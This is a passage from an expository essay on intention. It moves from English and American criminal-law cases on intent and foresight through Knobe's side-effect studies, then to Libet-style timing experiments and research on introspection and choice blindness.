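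Moloney's case also shows how a motive can be evidence even if it is not part of the crime. Someone who hears that a man loved his stepfather may reasonably doubt that he meant to shoot him. Bridge argued only that this doubt disappears once we know that the man realised where the gun was pointing. In an earlier case, Hyam set fire to a romantic rival's house, killing two of the rival's children. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter if her motive was to frighten her rival. Lord Hailsham instead inferred her intention from her actions. She had first made sure that her former lover was not in the house, and she had taken care not to wake the people who were.

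### Results that are virtually certain

Bridge rejected the idea that foreseeing a probable result is the same as intending it, but did not make clear how certain the result had to be. The House of Lords returned to the question in *R v Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure the child. But in English law, an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder, so the jury still had to decide whether he had that intention.

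The trial judge said that they could find that he did if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was wrong and again replaced murder with manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that a person who knowingly takes a substantial risk is reckless, and that the judge's phrase had blurred the line between recklessness and intention. When a defendant may not have wanted the result, the jury may find that he intended it only if two conditions are met:

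- Death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention.
- The defendant appreciated that it was.

Steyn admitted that this rule may let some terrorists escape a murder conviction. If a terrorist plants a bomb and warns the public in time, he may expect a disposal team to come without being virtually certain that any of them will die. Steyn thought a manslaughter conviction would be enough, since it can also carry a life sentence.

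It is unclear whether the rule defines intention or only governs how to prove it. In Steyn's view, a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But the wording of the direction states when a jury may find intention, not that it must. The commentary *Woollin* reads Bridge's speech in *Moloney* as treating foresight merely as evidence, except where the defendant foresaw the result as morally certain. On that reading, a jury that convicts on the basis of such foresight has classified the defendant's state of mind as intention without discovering any further aim.

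Anscombe's hired man pumps the poisoned water for his wages. If he knows that the household is virtually certain to die, a jury can find that he intended the deaths, but under Duff's test they are only a side effect.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute on which many states have drawn, divides guilty states of mind into acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A person acts purposely with respect to a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. So a conspirator who pumps because he wants the household dead kills purposely, while the hired man kills knowingly. The Code makes both guilty of murder without treating them as having the same aim.

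Even so, the Code's vocabulary does not settle what "intention" means. The Pennsylvania legislature's *General requirements of culpability* defines "intentionally" as the Code defines "purposely". The hired man would therefore not kill intentionally under that definition, although an English jury could find that he intended to kill. Steyn said that "intent" need not mean exactly the same thing throughout the criminal law. Judges and legislators choose a definition partly to decide who deserves which conviction, so their disagreement is poor evidence that either side has misunderstood the mind.

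The phrase "conscious object" is more informative about awareness, but it does not require a felt experience of intending. Bridge's question about what was present to Moloney's mind does not require one either, because Bridge asked only whether Moloney realised where the gun was pointing. The judges also did not suggest that Moloney must have deliberated, and the trial judge told the jury that an intention can be impulsive.

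### Intending to kill if necessary

In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court considered a case of conditional intent. A federal statute made it a crime to take a car by force or intimidation "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Holloway's accomplice testified that they had planned to steal cars without hurting the drivers, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The trial judge told the jury that a conditional intent was enough.

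The Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens reasoned for the majority that Congress was unlikely to have wanted a law that applied only to carjackers determined to harm the driver whatever happened. Most carjackers threaten violence to get the car, and have no need to hurt a driver who hands over the keys. But the Court also held that a bluff, such as pointing a gun one would never fire, may amount to intimidation without showing the required intent.

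Justice Scalia objected that people do not speak this way. If a friend is seriously ill, he wrote, one would not say "I intend to go to his funeral next week" without adding "if he dies". Scalia thought that "intent" without qualification never refers to a purpose that depends on something the speaker hopes will not happen. Justice Thomas, who also dissented, pointed out that the statute did not define "intent" and that federal criminal law, unlike some state codes, had no general provision extending it to conditional cases.

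Scalia's example is more convincing about what we may say than about what we may intend. Davidson's explanation of why it sounds odd to say "I intend to go, but I may not" also applies here. Stating the intention without its condition would mislead a listener, even if the speaker had firmly decided to go if his friend died. The carjacker had likewise decided what he would do if a driver resisted, so his state of mind differed from that of a bluffer or a thief who had not thought about resistance. Scalia could accept this and still say that a criminal statute should use words as its readers would expect.

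Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A man who picks up a coat at a party, meaning to take it home only if it turns out to be his, does not intend to steal it.

### What people say makes an action intentional

Judges are trained and follow precedent, so their usage may differ from that of ordinary speakers. Malle and Knobe investigated ordinary usage in *The Folk Concept of Intentionality* (1997). They first asked students to rate how intentional behaviours such as sweating or inviting someone to dinner were. Only some of the students received a definition of "intentional", but both groups gave similar ratings, and individual students largely agreed with one another, which suggests that they already shared a concept.

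The researchers then asked students to explain what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. About half mentioned an intention or decision to act. Roughly four in ten mentioned the person's beliefs or thoughts about the action and its effects, and about a quarter mentioned a desire for some outcome. Nearly a quarter mentioned awareness, meaning the person knew what she was doing while she did it.

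The remaining three quarters of the students may have left awareness out because they took it for granted, so their answers don't show that they think people can act intentionally without it. Few people would mention wheels if asked what it means to drive to work, though they assume the car has them. Answers to an open question show what comes to mind first. To find out whether people consider awareness necessary, researchers would have to describe a person who acts without it and ask whether she acted intentionally.

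Malle and Knobe also tested whether skill matters, using stories in which somebody tries to do something difficult and succeeds. Students were much less likely to say that he did it intentionally if he succeeded by luck, even when they agreed that he intended to do it. Ordinary speakers therefore appear to require skill for intentional action but not for intention. This supports separating the two ideas, as Bratman did for other reasons.

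### The chairman and the environment

The best-known survey in this field is Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one story he adds that it will also harm the environment, and in the other that it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms or helps the environment as predicted.

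When the environment suffered, 82 percent of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it benefited, only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference when he asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to capture a hill. In one version the lieutenant knows the order will move them into the line of fire, in the other he knows it will move them out of it, and in both he doesn't care.

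*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which tested well-known findings in many countries, repeated the chairman study with a much larger sample of nearly 8,000 people. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the chairman had acted intentionally. The average was about 5.3 for harm and 2.2 for help. The difference is almost certainly real, but researchers disagree about its cause.

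Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Others think that it interferes with how people apply the concept. People may be so keen to blame the chairman that they exaggerate his guilt, in which case their answers are mistaken by their own standards. Adams and Steadman (2004) suggested that the answers depend on what a denial would imply in conversation. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, which people do not want to do.

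Machery (2008) argued that people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a drawback that someone accepts for the sake of a benefit, whether or not it is morally wrong. In his example, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop. If he learns that its price has gone up by a dollar and says that he does not care, nearly everybody says that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though paying it is not wrong. If he learns instead that the smoothie comes in a free commemorative cup, and again does not care, fewer than half say that he got the cup intentionally. But paying the dollar is also a means of getting the smoothie, so the example is a poor match for the chairman's case.

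Holton proposed that the difference is about norms. On his account, a person who knowingly breaks a rule does so intentionally, but a person who complies with a rule does so intentionally only if the rule guides him. This proposal can explain another of Knobe's findings, which blame cannot. When a businessman in Nazi Germany knowingly violated a racist law as a side effect of seeking profit, most people said that he had violated it intentionally, although they presumably thought the violation was a good thing.

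People's answers also depend on which descriptions they are offered. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?*, let people choose among several descriptions of what the chairman had done. Few said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, and people preferred to say that he had done so knowingly. Some of Knobe's respondents may therefore have answered "yes" because that was the closest they could get to saying that the chairman knew what he was doing and went ahead. When people can choose between "intentionally" and "knowingly", they draw much the same distinction as the Model Penal Code.

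These findings do not establish what kind of mental state an intention is. Knobe gave the chairman the same aim, knowledge and indifference in both stories, so if people answer differently, the difference cannot come from anything they have discovered about his intention. It is therefore risky to base a theory of the mind on how people use the word "intentionally".

### Where lay people and courts part

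In the harmful version of Knobe's story, most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. *Woollin* would allow that verdict, because the vice-president tells him that the programme will harm the environment, so he foresees the harm as virtually certain. But a rule about foresight would apply equally to the helpful version, where most people refuse to say that he acted intentionally. So they are not following the judges' rule, even though they agree with the judges about the harmful case.

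Professional training may not remove this tendency. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that French judges were more willing to call a side effect intentional when the harm was severe than when it was mild, even though the person in the story had the same attitude in both cases. This is a good reason for judges to give juries a test that does not mention how bad the result was.

Courts and ordinary speakers disagree more sharply about motive. In *How Inferred Motives Shape Moral Judgements* (2022), Carlson and colleagues reviewed psychological research and concluded that people may think less of a helpful act if they suspect self-interest, and may partly excuse a harmful act if the motive was principled. People also judge someone's character by her motives even when she has not acted on them, and use the motives they infer to predict what she will do next. Most observers would therefore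 think better of Mara than of Nora, though both women keep a brother company.

This research suggests that jurors who follow the rule about motive have to set aside something they would normally rely on. It does not prove that ordinary people would reject the verdict in *Inglis*. Someone can think a mother much less wicked than a contract killer and still call both murderers, and ten of the twelve jurors did convict her. Carlson and colleagues also use "motive" in both of its senses, so their conclusion covers some aims that a court would treat as part of a person's intention.

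Jurors may find it even harder to tell one guilty state of mind from another. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), using short stories in which a man causes harm with different states of mind. Even without the Model Penal Code's definitions, people could usually tell purposeful conduct, negligent conduct and blameless accidents apart. But they could not reliably distinguish a man who knew he would cause harm from one who was reckless and knew only that he might, which was the difference between murder and manslaughter in *Woollin*.

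## Timing experiments and clinical cases on awareness of intention

Some of Malle and Knobe's students mentioned awareness when they explained what "intentionally" means, but they did not have to say what kind of awareness they meant. It cannot be constant awareness, since Mara keeps her intention while she sleeps. But someone who claims that intentions must be conscious might mean any of these:

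- Felt experience: a person who intends something feels it, for example as an urge to get up and go.
- Present thought: she is thinking about what she intends.
- Ability to report: she could say what she intends if somebody asked her.
- Prior awareness: she becomes aware of the intention, in one of these ways, before she starts to act on it.

As Mara locks her front door, she may feel nothing in particular and be thinking about her ticket, but she could tell a neighbour at once that she was locking up. She can report her intention without feeling it or thinking about it, which is close to what Anscombe called knowledge without observation. Most laboratory experiments have instead tested awareness of an intention before the action, usually in the form of a feeling.

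The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes intentions to do something now, which he calls proximal, from intentions to do something later, which he calls distal. Mara's plan for Saturday is distal until the train is in front of her with its doors open, when she needs a proximal intention to get on. She may be much more aware of the distal intention than of the proximal one. She remembers deciding on the visit and has apologised to the choirmaster, but she might step onto the train while talking on the phone and notice nothing she would call an intention to step. We could therefore learn about her intention to step from an experiment on the moment before a movement, without learning anything about her intention to visit.

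### Libet's clock

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered that the voltage at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative before people move of their own accord. This change, the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, investigated whether people become aware of intending to move as early as that. Their procedure went as follows:

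1. A student sits in a reclining chair and watches a spot of light circle the edge of a small screen, like the tip of a second hand. Each revolution takes 2.56 seconds, so one "second" on the dial lasts about 43 milliseconds (ms).
2. He lets the spot go round once. After that he bends his fingers or wrist sharply whenever he feels like it, without planning when.
3. Electrodes on his forearm record when the muscle becomes active, while others record the voltage on his scalp.
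4. The spot moves on before it stops, so that its final position gives nothing away. The student then reports where it was when he first became aware of wanting to move.
5. After 40 movements, the experimenters line up the scalp recordings by the moment of muscle activity and average them, because a single recording is too noisy to show the readiness potential.

The results come from five students, each of whom attended at least six sessions.

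| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series where the student recalled planning some movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series where he recalled no planning | 535 ms |
| He becomes aware of wanting to move, by his own report | 204 ms |
| He becomes aware of actually moving, by his own report | 86 ms |

The readiness potential began before the average reported time of awareness in all 37 series. Even when the students said every movement had been spontaneous, the potential usually began about a third of a second before awareness. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to initiate such movements unconsciously. They thought a person could still consciously stop the movement in the last 150 to 200 ms, and some students reported urges that they had suppressed. They also accepted that people might consciously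 initiate actions that they deliberate about first.

To test how well the students used the clock, the experimenters gave them weak pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students placed these pulses 47 ms too early. Correcting for this error would put their awareness closer to the movement and widen the gap. More oddly, the students reported being aware of moving before the muscle was active. Libet and colleagues suggested that people notice the brain's outgoing command rather than the movement itself. Alternatively, such reports may be wrong by several hundredths of a second. The experimenters could check the reported pulse times against the real ones, but they had no such check for reports about wanting to move.

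Three of the five students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had felt no urge beforehand. If these movements were intentional, a person can act intentionally without first feeling an intention. But the students may have felt an urge and forgotten it, or the movements may have been involuntary twitches, which would also have surprised them.

### Urge, preparation or intention

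Libet and colleagues wrote that the brain "decides" to initiate the act, or at least prepares to. Mele objected that deciding and preparing are very different. The early part of the readiness potential might reflect an urge to move soon, preparation for a movement the person has not yet settled on, or something that will later cause an intention. If so, the intention might appear at about the time the students reported, and the experiment would not show that it was unconscious.

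The instructions strengthen this objection. The experimenters told the students they could call the experience they were timing an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and most chose "wanting" or "urge". But someone can have an urge to move without being settled on moving, as the students did when they suppressed one urge and waited for the next.

Mele also appealed to reaction times. Haggard and Magno (1999) had people watch a clock like Libet's and respond to a signal. On average the muscle became active 231 ms after the signal. If these people heard the signal, formed an intention to respond and then moved, all within 231 ms, it would be strange for an intention in Libet's experiment to take more than 500 ms to produce a similar movement. This argument works only if they formed a new intention when they heard the signal. They had already agreed to respond, so the signal may merely have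 triggered a movement they had settled on earlier.

Libet's students had also made an agreement before they moved. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that they had consciously decided to bend a finger before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. In Mele's terms, each student had a conscious distal intention to move at some point during the trial. Even if no conscious proximal intention started the movement, that would not show that the student moved without any conscious intention.

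### Working out when one decided

Libet's comparison also depends on people knowing, at least roughly, when they became aware. Banks and Isham (2009) tested this in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* by misleading people about when they had moved. In one experiment, people heard a beep 5 to 60 ms after they acted, which suggested that they had acted at that moment. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided. With every delay except the shortest, the time they gave was after their muscles had started to respond. In another experiment, people watched their own hand on video delayed by 120 ms and placed the decision 44 ms later than they did without the delay.

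A beep cannot change when an earlier decision happened, so people must work out the time of the decision partly from when they seem to have acted. Errors of this size are too small to explain a gap of 350 ms. But if the reported time is an inference, it may be wrong by more than these experiments revealed. An inference based on the action would tend to place awareness too close to the action, so people may have been aware of their intentions well before they said they were.

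*Decoding time from space* (2026) explains that Libet believed people become conscious of a touch about half a second after the brain detects it, but experience it as happening at the moment of contact. On his own theory, then, people can honestly report when an experience seemed to occur and still be wrong about when it did. Banks and Isham's results raise a similar doubt about the timing of decisions, but neither suggests that people are wrong about what they intended.

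### Waiting for a fluctuation

Other researchers have questioned whether the readiness potential is preparation. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down at random. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that people in Libet's task raise this activity closer to the threshold for starting a movement, then wait for a random fluctuation to push it over.

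Researchers who line up their recordings by the start of a movement and average backwards leave out the times when brain activity rose in the same way but no movement followed. This would produce a readiness potential even if nothing in the brain had decided to move a second in advance. Similarly, someone who studied a sea wall only when waves came over it would always find that the water had been rising just beforehand. She might conclude that the sea prepares to flood the road, because she would have missed the times when the water rose in the same way and fell back.

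In the model, the level of activity, x, changes over each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a steady push from the instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and ξ is a new random number at each step, scaled by c. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, simulated the same model with I = 0.11, k = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.298. Without the random term, x would settle at I/k = 0.22, which is below the threshold, so only a fluctuation can set off a movement.

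Schurger and colleagues chose their model's settings to match how long 16 people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model produced an average curve that closely matched the readiness potential, at least until 150 ms before the movement. This is a better test than fitting the curve directly, because the researchers could not adjust the settings to make the two curves match.

They also interrupted people with a click, which told them to press the button as quickly as possible. If activity is always drifting, people should respond faster when the click comes while activity is near the threshold. During the half second before the click, the voltage was indeed more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third, even though nobody could have known the click was coming. The researchers excluded the 4 percent of trials in which people said they had been about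 to move anyway.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. In Schurger and colleagues' version of Libet's task, people reported an urge to move 152 ms before moving, so there may be no long gap between decision and awareness. Schurger and colleagues claimed only that the readiness potential could consist of fluctuations.

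Preparation may still play some part. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people skip the wait for a target whenever they liked, and compared these skips with instructed ones. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the self-chosen skips, which suggests that a similar process occurs each time. But the accumulator model could also reproduce this result if the researchers assumed that its random input weakens before a movement.

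### Recordings from single neurons

Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of many cells. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, instead recorded 1,019 individual neurons in 12 people who moved a finger at a time they chose. According to the medical news site MDedge, these were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. Like Libet's students, the patients reported when they had first felt the urge to move.

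Fried and colleagues recorded 760 neurons in the medial frontal lobe, which helps to control movement. Of these, 55 fired faster than usual and 73 more slowly before the reported decision. The changes began up to about 1,500 ms beforehand. From groups of such neurons, the researchers could predict a decision to move at least 70 percent of the time.

This makes it very unlikely that Libet's early signal was an accident of recording from the scalp, but it does not show that the cells represented an intention. As Schurger and colleagues point out, these researchers also worked backwards from movements, so random activity that happened to end in a movement would look like a build-up here too. Activity can also predict a movement without being a decision to make it, just as Mara's worry about her brother on Tuesday lets us predict fairly well that she will visit him, before she has settled on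 going.

### Choices that matter

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared choices that have consequences with choices people have little reason to make one way or the other, such as whether to bend a finger now or two seconds from now. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, people pressed a key to choose which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed.

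People took about 2.3 seconds over the consequential choices and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their consequential choices matched the preferences they had given beforehand 91 percent of the time, while their arbitrary choices matched them 52 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. So they seem to have deliberated only when the choice mattered.

The readiness potential appeared clearly before arbitrary choices but not before consequential ones. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a reliable downward trend in voltage before arbitrary choices, and only 5 did before consequential ones. Slower responses do not seem to explain this, since the difference remained when the researchers compared the quicker half of participants on consequential choices with the slower half on arbitrary ones. The evidence that the signal was absent before consequential choices is weaker. The first statistical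 test was inconclusive, and a second, which measured the voltage against a later baseline, gave moderate support.

This result undermines any argument that extends Libet's findings on finger movements to decisions about money, marriage or a sick brother. If the readiness potential were the brain's general sign of an unconscious decision, it should have appeared before both kinds of choice. Its absence before the consequential choices does not show that they were conscious, because they may have had unconscious causes that this signal would not reveal.

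The two kinds of choice may also have more in common than the scalp recordings suggest. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), researchers scanned the brains of 26 people working out the moves in a puzzle. Several frontal and parietal areas were more active when participants found their own solution than when they followed instructions. Parts of these areas are also active when people simply choose a movement. Such scans measure the location of brain activity much more precisely than its timing, so they provide little evidence about whether awareness came first.

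### Asking people before they act

Since people may reconstruct the time of a decision after acting, some researchers have interrupted them before they act. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) asked people to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. Now and then, the researchers interrupted them between words with a beep and asked whether they had been about to type the next one. If they said yes, they had to name the word.

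The beep interrupted the action, so the researchers had to use the length of each person's usual pauses to estimate when she would have started typing. People became more likely to say yes as that time approached. The chance of a yes reached one half about 1,081 ms before the estimated start in the first experiment (23 participants) and 1,295 ms before it in the second (28 participants). The first figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,800 ms, but even 400 ms is earlier than the 204 ms in Libet's experiment.

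Matsuhashi and Hallett had proposed an explanation for differences like this. When preparation for an action is still weak, a person may be able to report an intention if prompted, but she will not notice it on her own until the preparation is stronger. Libet's clock would then measure when people notice an intention rather than when they could first report it. Mara at her front door would be an everyday example, since she can tell her neighbour what she is doing even if she would never have remarked on it herself.

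Asking the question might also create the intention it is meant to detect. Someone searching her memory for an animal might think of "giraffe" only after the beep, yet sincerely say that she had been about to type it. Gavenas and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in a simpler task. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. If a tone sounded before a student pressed the key, the student had to hold back and say whether they had been preparing to press.

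The students were rarely unsure of the answer. But among the 20 who showed a clear readiness potential, the signal before the tone was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no. It was stronger when they failed to stop themselves from pressing. Gavenas and colleagues think earlier researchers may have mixed these failures with ordinary "yes" answers, making it look as though the readiness potential reflected awareness. When the students did hold back, the results best fitted a model in which they based their answers on how their brain activity changed during the 200 ms after the tone. If that is right, we cannot tell from such an answer what the person was aware of before the question.

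Huang and colleagues did find a stronger signal of this kind before a "yes". They left out cases in which people seemed to type straight through the beep, but they did not tell people to hold back, so they may not have removed every action that was already too late to stop. Their task has an advantage, though, because a person who can name the word has given some evidence of what she intended, whereas "yes, I was preparing" could be a guess about a feeling. Neither experiment shows whether people could have reported the intention before anyone asked.

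### Stimulating the brain

Surgeons sometimes pass a weak current through a patient's brain to find areas they must not damage. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported stimulating the supplementary motor area, a region in the medial frontal lobe, in 13 people with epilepsy. Stimulating some sites made patients feel an urge to move a particular part of the body. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, a stronger current at the same site produced the movement itself.

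In a 2009 study, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal lobe in three of the patients, all three said they wanted to move, for example to lick their lips. With a stronger current, these patients believed they had moved, although the researchers detected no muscle activity. When the researchers stimulated the premotor cortex, nearer the front of the brain, in the other four, those patients moved their mouths or limbs but denied having done so.

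If even one patient feels a strong wish to lick his lips while his muscles remain still, the feeling does not depend on the movement. But seven patients are too few to show how common such responses are. These patients also had diseased brains, and current from an electrode is a crude substitute for normal activity, so we cannot assume that the same areas produce the wish to move in everyday life.

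It is less clear whether any of these patients had an intention. A man can suddenly want to lick his lips, for no reason he can think of, without deciding to do it, just as the students felt an urge and let it pass. The patients who moved without knowing it are not examples of unconscious intention either, because the electrode forced their movements and they did not move on purpose. These cases therefore show that a feeling of wanting to move and a movement can occur separately, but not that a person can intend to move without being aware of it.

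### Anarchic hands and irresistible objects

Some people with brain damage make complicated movements that look purposeful but that they do not want to make. In anarchic hand, one hand grasps or uses things against the wishes of the patient, who may have to restrain it with the other. The damage usually affects the medial frontal lobe or the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. Goldberg and colleagues described two such patients in 1981. The neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala has described another, Mrs GP, whose left hand picked up leftover fish bones during dinner and put them in her mouth, to her dismay.

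Mrs GP knew what her hand was doing, so awareness of a purposeful movement is not enough to make it intentional. She had no commitment to eating the fish bones. She had not decided or planned to eat them, and she would have stopped her hand if she could. On Castelfranchi's account of goals, we might still say that some process in her brain represented having the bones in her mouth as a goal. But that would be a reason to distinguish a goal that guides a movement from a person's intention, not to say that she unconsciously intended to eat the bones.

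In utilisation behaviour, which François Lhermitte described in 1983, people with frontal lobe damage pick up and use whatever is put in front of them. A patient already wearing glasses might put a second pair on top. When Lhermitte asked patients why they did this, they said they had thought he wanted them to. This was a reasonable answer, since a doctor had just handed them the objects. In 1989 Shallice and colleagues therefore studied one patient, known as LE, while objects unrelated to his tests lay around him, and he still used the objects.

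Unlike Mrs GP, these patients do not usually struggle against what they are doing or complain that someone else seems to be doing it. They can also give a reason for it. If the sight of the object made them act, they may have arrived at that reason afterwards, much as Banks and Isham's volunteers worked out when they had decided. But they may instead form ordinary intentions too readily because the damage has left them unable to dismiss an idea. A single case is not enough to decide between these explanations. LE's case shows that using an object does not always depend on an invitation from the doctor, but it does not show that he used it without intending to.

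### What would count as an unconscious intention

The timing experiments count most strongly against the idea that a felt urge must come before the brain begins to prepare a movement. Even if that idea is false, a person could become aware of a proximal intention as soon as she forms it, because the early preparation may not be an intention. Felt experience also seems the least plausible requirement because the students' surprise movements are weak evidence that people can act on purpose without it, and because stimulation can produce a wish to move without any sign that the person is settled on moving.

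None of these experiments shows that someone can have an intention that she would be unable to report even if asked. To find one, researchers would need evidence of the intention that did not depend on her saying that she had it, and an early brain signal is not good enough evidence while its meaning remains in dispute. They would have to look instead at what she does over a longer period, for example whether she searches for means and changes course when something gets in the way. (Psychologists who study goals that people pursue without noticing have tried to do this.)

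Distal intentions are even further from what these experiments measured. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) suggests that intentions may contribute to an action at stages other than the start of the movement. Mara's plan led her to buy a ticket, miss rehearsal and set an alarm, and it would have done so even if every step she took towards the train had begun without a conscious urge. Experiments that use a clock that goes round every 2.56 seconds cannot test whether such a plan must be conscious. An experiment that did would have to follow the plan for days and check whether it still guided a person who never thought of it or could not say what it was.

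## Experiments on motives and goals that people do not notice

Suppose Nora tells a neighbour that she is visiting her brother because he is lonely, and she believes it. If her real motive is greed, she is wrong about her motive, but she still knows that she is going to visit him. She might also have a goal she does not notice. For example, she might keep steering the conversation towards his will and be surprised when he points this out. It would be much stranger if she were settled on visiting him without knowing it, so that she bought a ticket and skipped rehearsal while sincerely denying that she had any plans for Saturday.

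An experiment that reveals one of these kinds of ignorance may provide no evidence about the others. Psychologists have good evidence that people misunderstand what influences them. Their evidence for unnoticed goals is weaker, and hardly any of it concerns intentions.

### Mistaken explanations of one's own behaviour

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot tell what influenced their judgements and actions. They reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour without changing what people said about themselves. In one, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and were then asked to go through it again. The experimenters told some of them that the research was very important, and others only that the experimenters were curious about what would happen. The people given the weaker reason for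 agreeing learned better the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they had justified their choice to themselves by deciding that the shocks did not hurt much. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

In another experiment, people wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had freely chosen to do so. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and said it had not changed.

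Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their behaviour by relying on a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the actual cause. These explanations will therefore be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, but an outsider with the same theory could do equally well.

The best-known example is Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this case are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may know that one pair seemed softer and that she took it for that reason, but she cannot observe that another pair would have seemed softer on the right, because only a comparison between many choices can show this.

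The position of the stockings was not a motive either, since nobody chose a pair for the sake of its being on the right. The shoppers did not know a cause of their choice, but they may still have known their motive, which was presumably to pick the best pair. In the shock experiment, the wish to justify a choice is closer to a motive, but even there people knew what they had agreed to do.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence also has a statistical weakness. They inferred that people were unaware of a change because groups did not differ significantly in what they said, but a single question about pain may be too crude to detect a small difference. Nisbett and Wilson asked the original researchers whether people's reports matched their behaviour within each group. Only three still had the data and could check, and all three found correlations close to zero.

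### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed people the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph instead. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people pointed out the swap on only 13 percent of those trials. Otherwise they usually accepted the wrong face and explained why they had chosen it, which psychologists call choice blindness.

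Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the swap but say nothing. They asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. The computer later showed each person the wrong picture eight times. People objected to 56 percent of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked the participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. The participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps that they had clearly let pass. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, as pupils do when something is surprising.

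When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, which are closer to Johansson's photographs, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not pointed out at the time. Some may have noticed a swap but forgotten which face it involved, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Others may have guessed correctly once they knew about the trick. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a similar gap between noticing a swap and mentioning it. Adolescents pointed out about 10 percent of swaps at the time, but the figure rose above half when the researchers counted later reports. The 13 percent figure therefore probably understates how often people notice a swap, although some people do seem to miss it.

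Even people who notice a swap can give reasons for a choice they did not make, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the speaker acted for the reasons she gives. But participants knew which face they were choosing when they pointed at it, so choice blindness is not an example of an unconscious intention. They later lost track of that choice, and nothing depended on it. Mara would soon notice if her train took her to the wrong town, because the rest of her plan depends on where she arrives. Swaps may also be easier to notice when the options are familiar. According to Grassi and colleagues, children in one experiment noticed about 85 percent of swaps between chocolate brands they knew.

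### Motives in stories and in questionnaires

Some psychologists think people have lasting motives that they cannot describe. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished the motives people attribute to themselves from implicit motives, which show in what people spontaneously enjoy and seek out. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* describes implicit motives as preferences for certain kinds of feeling, such as the warmth of close relationships or a sense of strength. Since people cannot report these preferences directly, researchers ask them to write stories about pictures and score the stories for themes such as success, friendship and influence.

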